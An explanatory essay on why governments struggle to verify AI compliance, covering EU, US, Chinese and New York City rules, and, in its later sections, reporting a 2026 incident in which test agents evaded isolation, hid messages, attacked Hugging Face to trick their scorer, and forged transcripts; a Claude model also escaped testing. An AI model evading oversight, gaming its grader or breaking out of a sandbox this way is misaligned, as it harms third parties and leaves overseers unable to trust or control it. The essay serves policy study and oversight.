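# Why governments struggle to monitor AI compliance, and what verification technology could add

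## What compliance monitoring has to confirm

Compliance monitoring is how a government routinely checks whether the people and companies it regulates follow the rules. Tax offices compare returns with bank records, food inspectors visit kitchens, and environmental agencies sample what comes out of chimneys and pipes. In recent years governments have also begun to write binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and someone has to check whether companies follow them.

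A food inspector can measure a refrigerator's temperature with a thermometer, but an inspector visiting an AI company cannot see what a system has learned, how it treats different people or how much computing went into building it. The company also holds most of the evidence. This is why there is interest in verification technology, meaning hardware, software or mathematics that produces or checks evidence a government can rely on without trusting the company.

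### From public aim to response

Any system of control needs three capacities, on an account that the legal scholar Julia Black (2002), in *Critical Reflections on Regulation*, takes from cybernetics, the study of control systems. It must set a standard, gather information and change behaviour. If one of these is missing, there is no control in the cybernetic sense. (Black would still call the result regulation, only ineffective regulation.)

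For AI, it helps to divide the work more finely, into five linked parts: public aim, written rule, required evidence, check and response. The public aim is the result lawmakers want. In the case of a power station, that is clean air for nearby residents. The written rule turns that aim into a requirement that a firm can follow and an official can tell has been broken, such as an hourly limit on the station's sulphur dioxide emissions. The required evidence is whatever the firm must record or hand over. It has to bear on the rule and should be hard to fake. The check compares this evidence with the rule and, where possible, with the actual emissions from the chimney. The response is what the government then does, from sending a warning letter to prosecuting, and it has to come while it can still make a difference. A mistake in one part carries into later ones, so even a faultless check of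 the wrong number cannot show whether the air is clean.

The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has monitored compliance for decades. In EPA's *Monitoring Compliance*, monitoring covers everything an agency does to determine whether a facility obeys the law. Officials review a firm's reports off-site, send written demands for information that the firm must answer, follow up tips from the public and visit sites. A visit may be a walk-through of less than half a day or weeks of collecting samples. For a full evaluation under the Clean Air Act, inspectors review the reports and underlying records, look at the pollution controls and operating logs, and watch for visible emissions. They call for a stack test, which measures the gas in the chimney itself, only if they have no other way to determine compliance with the limits. So even in a mature field, officials work mostly from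 paper. They can do this because a stack test is available when they doubt the records, but AI regulators often have no equivalent test.

### Three kinds of rule

How much a check can confirm depends on how lawmakers wrote the rule. A prescriptive rule specifies how to comply. The regulation scholar Cary Coglianese gives the example of an order to install a hazard warning sign in a certain colour scheme. An inspector can confirm compliance at a glance, though the sign may not make anyone safer.

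A performance-based rule specifies the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the method. Under Canada's toy safety standard, for example, an examiner holds a sample of a doll's outer fabric at 45 degrees to a flame, and the toy fails if the fabric ignites within one second and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. The manufacturer may use any fabric and any treatment that passes. Such rules are only as good as the available measurements, and the flammability of cloth is easy to measure.

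Management-based rules require a firm to study its own risks and plan for them. They are for cases where no single method suits every firm and the result is hard to measure. Food safety is a standard example, and one of three fields that Coglianese and Lazer examined in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A food processor must work out where contamination could enter its production line and write a plan to prevent it. An official can easily confirm that the plan exists, but needs much more skill to judge whether it lists the right hazards and whether workers on the factory floor follow it.

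*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) surveys European, American and British policy and concludes that nearly all Western regulation of AI so far is management-based. In practice, an AI regulator therefore receives mostly a company's account of how it manages its own risks.

### Monitoring, audit and verification

Monitoring is continuous, while an audit is a structured examination of a system or company by someone other than the people responsible for it, and usually covers a single point in time. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, give two examples of audits from face recognition. In 2018, the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from several companies and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its systems in response. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology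 tested more than a hundred systems and also found large disparities between groups. Whittlestone and Clark would like governments to turn such occasional audits into continuous measurement.

Verification is narrower than monitoring or auditing. It means confirming a specific claim with evidence that does not depend on trusting whoever made the claim. Suppose a company states that it trained a system on 5,000 chips for three weeks. An official who files the company's log has done some monitoring, and an outside expert who studies the log and interviews the engineers has audited it. But if the company wrote the log and no independent evidence supports it, neither has verified the claim.

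### What an AI system consists of

In conventional software, programmers write the rules that turn an input into an output. In machine learning, the method behind most current AI, programmers write a learning procedure, and the computer uses it to derive the rules from data. Hadfield and Clark offer a very small case. A lender has records of past borrowers, with their age, gender and credit score and whether they repaid, and has a computer fit an equation to them:

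chance of repayment = *a* + *b* × age + *c* × gender + *d* × credit score

The equation is a **model**, and the numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are its **weights**. **Training** means searching for the weights that bring the model's predictions closest to the past records. **Inference** means using the finished model, as the lender does when entering a new applicant's details to get an answer.

Anyone can inspect this model. If *c* is far from zero, gender is affecting the prediction, and the lender can intervene. The large language models behind today's chatbots have billions or trillions of weights, and nobody can read them this way. To train one, a company runs thousands of **AI chips** for weeks or months. These processors carry out enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. The chips sit in a **data centre**, a building that provides the electricity, cooling and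 networking they need. Inference uses the same kind of chips and continues for as long as people use the model.

### Two duties as examples

The first duty is that a hiring tool must not disadvantage a protected group, meaning one covered by discrimination law, such as women or an ethnic minority. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after finding that it disproportionately recommended men. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) attributes this to the historical data behind the algorithm, in which men heavily outnumbered women.

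The second duty is to keep every training run within a declared size. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Lawmakers already use this measure, but to trigger legal duties rather than to cap the size of runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order of October 2023, which the Trump administration rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government.

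| Link | Hiring tool | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Public aim | A fair chance at work for everyone | No unusually powerful model built unobserved |
| Written rule | No disadvantage to a protected group | No run above the declared size |
| Required evidence | Results for real applicants, group by group | Number of chips, their speed and their hours of use |
| Check | Compare the groups on an agreed measure | Recalculate the total and look for computing left out |
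| Response | Correct or withdraw the tool | Stop the run before it passes the limit |

The two duties are hard to check for different reasons. The rule for training runs is simple, since the number of operations is either above the limit or below it, but the evidence may be misleading because a developer could leave some chips out of the count or split one run into several. An inspector who visits once a quarter could also easily miss a whole run. The same US order covered data centres capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, and at that speed a cluster working at full capacity would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. With the hiring tool, the difficulty starts with the rule itself, because an inspector must first establish what counts as a "disadvantage".

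### Where AI strains the chain

Hadfield and Clark call this earlier problem a "technical deficit", meaning that the rules lack the technical detail for developers and users of AI to know how their systems must perform. A rule can require that a system be fair, for example, without specifying how to measure fairness. Statisticians have many measures of fairness, and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

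An official enforcing a rule against "disadvantage" needs to know which measure of fairness the rule uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A tool that makes no mistakes will recommend 60 men and 40 women. It judges every applicant correctly, but it recommends 50% more men than women. A second tool recommends 50 of each, so it must reject at least ten qualified men and recommend at least ten unqualified women. Each tool is fair by one measure and unfair by another, and the official cannot tell from the word "disadvantage" alone which of them broke the rule. The choice of measure is not a question for engineers alone. Legislatures, judges and juries have traditionally settled what counts as discrimination, and Hadfield and Clark object to leaving the choice to industry committees.

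Governments have mostly hoped that private standards bodies would supply the missing detail. Hadfield and Clark think this hope is misplaced, and the main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, supports their view. It requires a business to adopt an AI policy, set objectives such as fairness, assess its impacts and keep records, but it lets the business decide what level of fairness is enough. An auditor could confirm that the business met every requirement without learning how any group of applicants fared.

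China is a partial exception. Its standard for generative AI requires developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should not refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from the first bank and no more than 5 per cent from the second. The standard shows that a determined government can fairly quickly write a rule with numbers that an official can check, but Hadfield and Clark say its effect on quality and cost remains unknown.

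The other problem they describe is that a learned system may not do what its designer intended, and better drafting would not fix that. An engine behaves as planned because its designer chose each part and knows what it is for, whereas a trained model follows rules that no person wrote. People also value AI for finding patterns that humans miss, so its makers may be badly placed to predict its behaviour or notice when it is wrong. They also sell it for general use, and the engineers behind a language model cannot test everything a customer will use it for. A regulator therefore learns less from checking the designer's intentions or care than it would with a car.

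The same distance explains why a prescriptive rule against using race as an input would not fix the hiring tool. An inspector could confirm that the column is absent, but a model can still learn to discriminate from other facts that correlate with race, such as zip codes, as Coglianese and Crum point out. They add that the ban may even stop a developer from finding the problem. They generally think AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed standards, though they make a sensible exception for narrow uses such as an AI-assisted car brake, which can take the same test as any other brake. Fixed standards are hardest to apply to general-purpose models, because nobody can list their uses in advance.

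Officials' lack of expertise explains some of the difficulty, but *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, an article in a computer science magazine, gives reason to think that training more inspectors would not be enough. It takes two checklists for governments buying AI, one from Canada and one from the World Economic Forum, and considers what fully qualified reviewers could confirm. Even they could not connect some measurements to the public aim they are meant to serve. For example, an expert can measure how often the people who labelled a set of traffic photographs disagreed with one another, but nobody can yet say what a given level of disagreement implies for the safety of a car trained on those photographs.

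In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the technical tools then available. They reported that there was no method to verify whether someone was training a large model, only proposals, such as chips that would count or limit their own computations.

Whittlestone and Clark anticipated much of this in 2021. They argued that governments lacked detailed and timely information about AI and should build their own capacity to measure it. Public bodies would set the objectives and keep the core data, even where outside researchers did some of the work. Otherwise, they expected the knowledge gap between companies and governments to widen, surprises to provoke hurried and imprecise laws, and industry to fund measurement schemes that suited its commercial interests. Jack Clark co-wrote both this proposal and the 2026 diagnosis,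 and works at Anthropic, one of the companies such rules would cover. The later article goes further and uses the technical deficit to argue for licensed private regulators.

Under the 2021 proposal, governments would track who controls the computing power for AI, but they would not demand privileged access to companies' internal information. Officials would examine what an ordinary customer could see. An agency could learn a lot about the hiring tool this way, by obtaining a copy and testing it. It could not check a training run this way, because the run takes place inside the developer's data centre, months before customers can buy anything.

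## Why a written rule can be met while its aim is missed

Lawmakers often cannot check the outcome they want, so they write the rule about a **proxy**, something easy to check that stands in for that outcome. Some proxies are excellent. *Management-Based Regulation* notes that a regulator can work out a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel going in, without a detector in the chimney. Chemistry fixes the relation between fuel and emissions, so an operator cannot weaken it by studying the rule.

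AI rules rely on proxies that are only loosely tied to the harm they are meant to prevent. Suppose lawmakers fear that someone will use a powerful model to cause a disaster. They cannot measure a disaster that has not happened, so they turn to the abilities that would make one possible. They cannot measure those abilities before the model exists either, so they set a threshold for the amount of computing used to train it. Each step makes the rule easier to check but a poorer guide to the danger. An official can confirm that a training run stayed under the threshold and still not know whether the model is dangerous.

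A rule can also miss its aim because it regulates the wrong activity. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, call a poor fit between a rule and the harm it is meant to prevent "regulatory mismatch". One of their examples is a restriction on language models to prevent bioweapons, which might achieve less than controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials. Models have improved greatly since they wrote, so their low estimate of the risk from chatbots may be out of date. But their point about fit does not depend on that estimate, because every AI company could obey the restriction and an attacker could still buy raw materials from a careless supplier.

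### The EU's training threshold

The AI Act's presumption about models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations comes from a chain of this kind. A developer whose model crosses the line must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. Engineers estimate the size of a run in advance with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

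Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it takes 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies, though customers might not notice any difference between the two models. Any numerical limit separates similar models in this way, which is tolerable on its own.

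A bigger problem is that the relation between computing and ability keeps changing. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* makes a fair case for thresholds, on the grounds that training compute predicts performance reasonably well and that a company that can afford so much of it can afford to comply. A training run of 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, but computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller firms. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have also complicated the relation because they get part of their ability from computing done during use, which the training total leaves out.

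Some recent proposals therefore count a whole company's spending on AI research or computing, although that total reveals little about any one model. Under the Act, the Commission can bring in a model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it should be left out. Either decision requires somebody to judge the model's abilities, the difficult task that the threshold was supposed to replace.

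### Documents and risk plans

For hiring tools, the Act relies on documents instead of a number. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists software that sorts CVs among the "high-risk" uses. The developer must manage risks throughout the tool's life, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation before selling the tool, and provide for logging and human oversight. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the developer then assesses its own compliance without an outside body.

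Suppose a developer identifies a risk that its tool will rank women too low. It tests the tool on past applicants in one country and finds a gap of two percentage points between men and women. It judges the remaining risk acceptable, a decision the Act leaves to the developer, and records all this in the file. A customer elsewhere then uses the tool with different applicants and jobs, and the gap is fifteen points. The file is accurate, and an official who reads it will find nothing missing. The Act also requires developers to monitor their systems after sale, which could reveal the larger gap, but only if customers record who applied and send the results back.

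### China's question banks

China's standard for generative AI looks much easier to enforce, since it sets required refusal rates for two banks of test questions. The current version, national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and followed a 2024 technical document. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the forbidden questions, so the standard also limits refusals of permitted ones to 5%.

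The score measures behaviour on a list of questions that the developer maintains. A developer could train its model on those questions and reach a perfect score, while the model still answered the same requests when they were reworded. Regular updates to the list make this harder, but the developer still chooses the questions.

A model that falls short of the 95% standard can also pass by chance, depending on which questions are sampled. Suppose an official draws 300 forbidden questions to test a model that would refuse only 93% of all such questions. The model passes if it answers no more than 15 of the 300, which will happen about one time in ten. Even a model that meets the standard can still answer one forbidden question in twenty, or 50,000 if users ask a million.

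### California's incident reports

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models that the state enacted in 2025, uses a definition as its proxy. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
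- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm, which in this law means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

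The public aim is presumably to warn the state before a dangerous failure grows, but most of the definition applies only after someone has been hurt. If a thief has copied a model's weights but not yet used them, the developer has nothing to report. Only the item on deception covers near misses, and under it the developer must first decide how much the catastrophic risk has risen. The break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 had no reported injuries, so an event like it could probably qualify only under that item. A broader definition would also have a drawback, because an office that receives a report of every odd output may overlook the serious one.

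### When each kind of rule works

These four rules fail in different ways, and lawmakers may have chosen the wrong kind of rule. According to Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation*, the choice depends on two conditions. If a government can measure the result cheaply, or has a proxy that tracks it closely, a performance-based rule will work. If firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, a prescriptive rule can work, because one good method will suit nearly everyone. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong case for management-based rules.

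AI mostly falls into this last group because its uses are so varied and change so quickly. Regulators can sometimes measure results, such as the rates at which a hiring tool selects men and women, but they cannot wait for rare disasters to happen in order to count them. Coglianese and Crum therefore recommend management-based rules for AI. They compare these rules to a leash, which allows movement as long as someone keeps hold of it.

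Holding a firm to a rule's aim is difficult. Coglianese and Lazer model a firm that first decides whether to plan, by studying its risks, and then whether to act on what it finds. Planning costs *C*, and acting has a payoff *M*, which may be negative. The firm expects a penalty of *P*₁ if it does not plan and *P*₂ if it plans but does not act. It will plan if the expected value of *M*, minus *C*, is greater than −*P*₁, and it will act if *M* is greater than −*P*₂.

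Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million. The expected payoff is $100,000, so the firm will look for it voluntarily if looking costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of discovering a problem that the government would force the firm to fix for $2 million. The expected payoff drops to −$100,000, so the firm is better off not looking. If looking costs $50,000, the expected penalty for not looking has to exceed $150,000 before the firm will do it. A government therefore discourages firms from looking when it makes them fix the problems they find but doesn't also penalize them for failing to look.

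Sometimes a firm's interests overlap enough with the public's that requiring it to plan helps even if the plan is not enforced. Massachusetts required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans, and about 80% of those surveyed reported carrying out at least some of their projects. Coglianese and Lazer think governments more often have to enforce both the planning and the implementation. To do so, a government needs access to the firm's data, the skill to tell whether the plan fits the data, and a way to see whether the firm follows it. American meat inspection fell short even with inspectors in every plant, because the inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate plans for controlling bacteria. AI meets the conditions that favour management-based rules, but hardly any government can yet supervise them in the way the theory requires.

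More detailed rules would be easier for inspectors to enforce, but they would lose the flexibility that made this kind of rule attractive. American food regulators compromised by adding tests for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* to their planning rules. New York City tried a similar mixture for hiring tools, requiring employers to commission a fixed calculation and publish the results.

### New York City's hiring law

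New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's **impact ratio** is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

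The employer also has great freedom to decide whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. As a result, two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students searched in October and November 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. After checking the findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They could not tell how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might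 have paid for an audit and kept it private. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot identify those that do not. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors have a commercial interest in more auditing, so their account is not conclusive, but it fits employers' incentives. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant win a discrimination suit.

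Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In this larger set, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. More troublingly, some of the figures had little to do with real hiring. The law lets employers pool data, so an audit on one employer's website might include little or no data on that employer's own applicants. Some audits used invented applicants whose scores came from a random number generator.

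Most audits, 83% of them, also lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and her colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that every unidentified applicant belonged to the same group:

selected ÷ (known + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (known + unknown)

Say a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, but this leaves out 20 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 20 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio rises to 1.08. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate is 45 ÷ 120 and the ratio falls to 0.75. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the study could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

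Even complete data would not fix a flaw in the measure itself. For tools that give scores, the law's measure compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top-scoring tenth of applicants could publish a perfect ratio of 1 even if almost all its interviews went to men.

The city did not enforce even the paperwork well. It relied on complaints, although few applicants can know which tool assessed them or whether the law covers it. In a December 2025 audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". Of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's client briefing. The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted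 audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same set.

The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so better procedure would probably have caught more violations. It has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and, where appropriate, demonstrations of tools, which would be an improvement on documents. The 17 possible violations were faults in what companies had posted, and neither review could determine whether any tool had treated an applicant unfairly.

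### Why technical standards lag

A good technical standard could have removed some of these faults, for instance by ruling out random scores or matching the calculation to the employer's real cut-off. For many other duties, nobody yet knows what to put in the standard. Guha and colleagues point out that some proposals require technology that does not exist, and that fixing one problem can worsen another. For example, requiring every system to explain its predictions may make those predictions less accurate. The systems also change while a committee negotiates the standard.

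The EU has already had to move its dates because of this. A developer that follows an official European standard gets a presumption that it has met the corresponding duty under the AI Act, so companies were waiting for these standards to learn what the law required. The Commission requested them in 2023, and the European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed them, as 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Act now takes effect in these stages:

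| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's powers to inspect and fine those developers; duties to disclose and label AI-generated content |
| December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent |
| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools |
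| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

National authorities, which will do much of the enforcing for high-risk systems, are also late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

### What codes, updates and automation could fix

Arguably, most of these faults exist because the rules are new, and governments can repair them. Codes of practice, which regulators draw up with industry and companies sign voluntarily, can appear sooner than formal standards. The EU's code on labelling AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations have signed, helps turn a general duty into something specific, such as a hidden mark that a computer can read. An official can test for a mark in seconds, although text is harder to mark reliably than images or sound.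 Governments can also raise a computing threshold or replace stale test questions, and New York could set a minimum ratio and require employers to file every audit with the city.

Automation might make it cheaper to keep up with the changes. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will do many of the tasks such laws create, including testing other models, watching for incidents and writing reports. They could not replace human testers where a rule requires them, or shorten a compulsory six-month wait. The paper also proposes a trigger that would delay a rule until AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. This addresses the objection that strict rules come too early and burden small firms most. However, the paper is about the cost of complying, and lowering that cost would not necessarily make reports more truthful.

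*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) outlines software that would continuously keep an AI system within the law. One program, the Inspector, compares the system's current state with the legal requirements. If it finds a violation, a second program, the Mechanic, alters the data, the model or the documents and runs the Inspector again, repeating this until the system passes. This would suit a hiring tool that changes every week, because a human assessment would be out of date almost as soon as it was finished.

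The loop would also have every weakness of the rule it enforces. Social scientists have long observed that a measurement becomes less reliable once people use it to make decisions, because those affected start trying to improve the measurement itself. A Mechanic that tries one repair after another until the Inspector passes the result would do this faster than any compliance department. If the rule compares scores above the median, nothing in it would direct the Mechanic to check the top tenth.

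Better rules would reduce that problem, but the Inspector also depends on its information. Marino and Lane say this information must be current and cover every aspect of the system that bears on the law, since an omission could lead the Inspector to pass a system that breaks the rules. They think both are feasible but laborious. The information must also be true, and some of it will come from parties nobody has reason to trust, such as outside suppliers of training data. Often the checker will have to confirm it without seeing the confidential material. Marino and Lane describe this as an open problem and list several methods under study.

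## What inspectors can see, and how much they can check

Governments have long sent inspectors to check what companies tell them. Inspectors can question engineers, read internal records and run their own tests. What they find depends on how many inspectors there are, what the company must show them, how much time they have and how many cases they can examine.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain the access it needs to do so, order a company to correct a problem, have a model taken off the market and impose fines, as 高 set out. Few regulators have comparable powers over AI. The unit that would carry out the evaluations had 36 people when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person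 team* (Stan, 2026).

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of the most powerful models received extra questions about their duties on large-scale risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer at a firm that represents model developers. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

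Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, described the Commission's requests to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request gets a second, and can be fined if it ignores that too. Fines for breaking the Act's rules can reach 3% of annual turnover.

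These are good questions, but the companies answer them themselves. The Office can check some answers easily, for example by asking outside evaluators what access they actually had. Someone with the right skills has to examine a test environment to find out whether it is secure, and 36 people cannot do that often.

The German broadcaster DW reported that in June 2026 US President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their public release, and that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, but it has relied on agreements with companies instead of a legal right to enter their premises or fine them.

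### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to break into software through one specified flaw. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands as it goes.) ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, the main purpose was to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

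Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

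Accounts differ on how the Commission found out. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, 高 reported. But a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed it privately before their incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. In Anthropic's case, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also writes that OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the AI Office. OpenAI therefore probably did notify the Office. The timing is less certain because it rests on the official's statement, which gave no date. The notice may have come before or after Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July.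 Either way, the Office relied on others to discover the attack.

Outsiders also found two less serious cases. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages, writing about 18,000 posts in two months. In May, agents also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Security researchers said the agents tried to exploit a flaw there, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI had filed no formal report on either case by mid-September. However, in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that a report on the wiki had arrived but would not say when.

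Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the break-in. It exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, but it does not exempt testing in the real world. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) explains that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules, while Herbosch concludes that OpenAI had to report it but that similar incidents in future might not have to be reported. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a review before public release, of the kind the United States ordered, would not have covered that model either. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, and this may give the Commission a stronger case.

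The Commission has so far conducted its inquiry in writing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December, nearly five months after the break-in, the Commission said it was still assessing the replies. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

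### Six days at OpenAI

The only outside investigation of the break-in was a private one. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and were not paid, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

The researchers agreed on seven questions with OpenAI in advance. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and whether the test itself had encouraged them. The agreement ruled out everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into computer systems, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. The researchers could not question the main model,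 which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of retrieving it themselves. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

In some ways OpenAI was generous. The researchers were originally due to have two days, and they started with about 285 transcripts (each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning) that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers say this greatly improved the report. An inspector with only two days and the company's first selection would have understood much less.

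Even with six days, they could not read the evidence, which consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. If each had been only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one transcript would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and all of them would take 65,000 hours. Reading the transcripts from this one incident at one company would take the EU's whole evaluation unit more than a year of full-time work.

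The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly. They left a large amount of data out of one draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and described one plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

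The evidence was not entirely reliable either. Some attacking agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The researchers found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every instance they found was an obvious small-scale test, but a skilful forgery would be harder to spot.

The researchers also said they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their wording and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. A government inspector with a legal right to the documents would not depend on being invited back. The AI Office has that right, but it would still have the same 1,300 transcripts to review.

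### How many checks are enough

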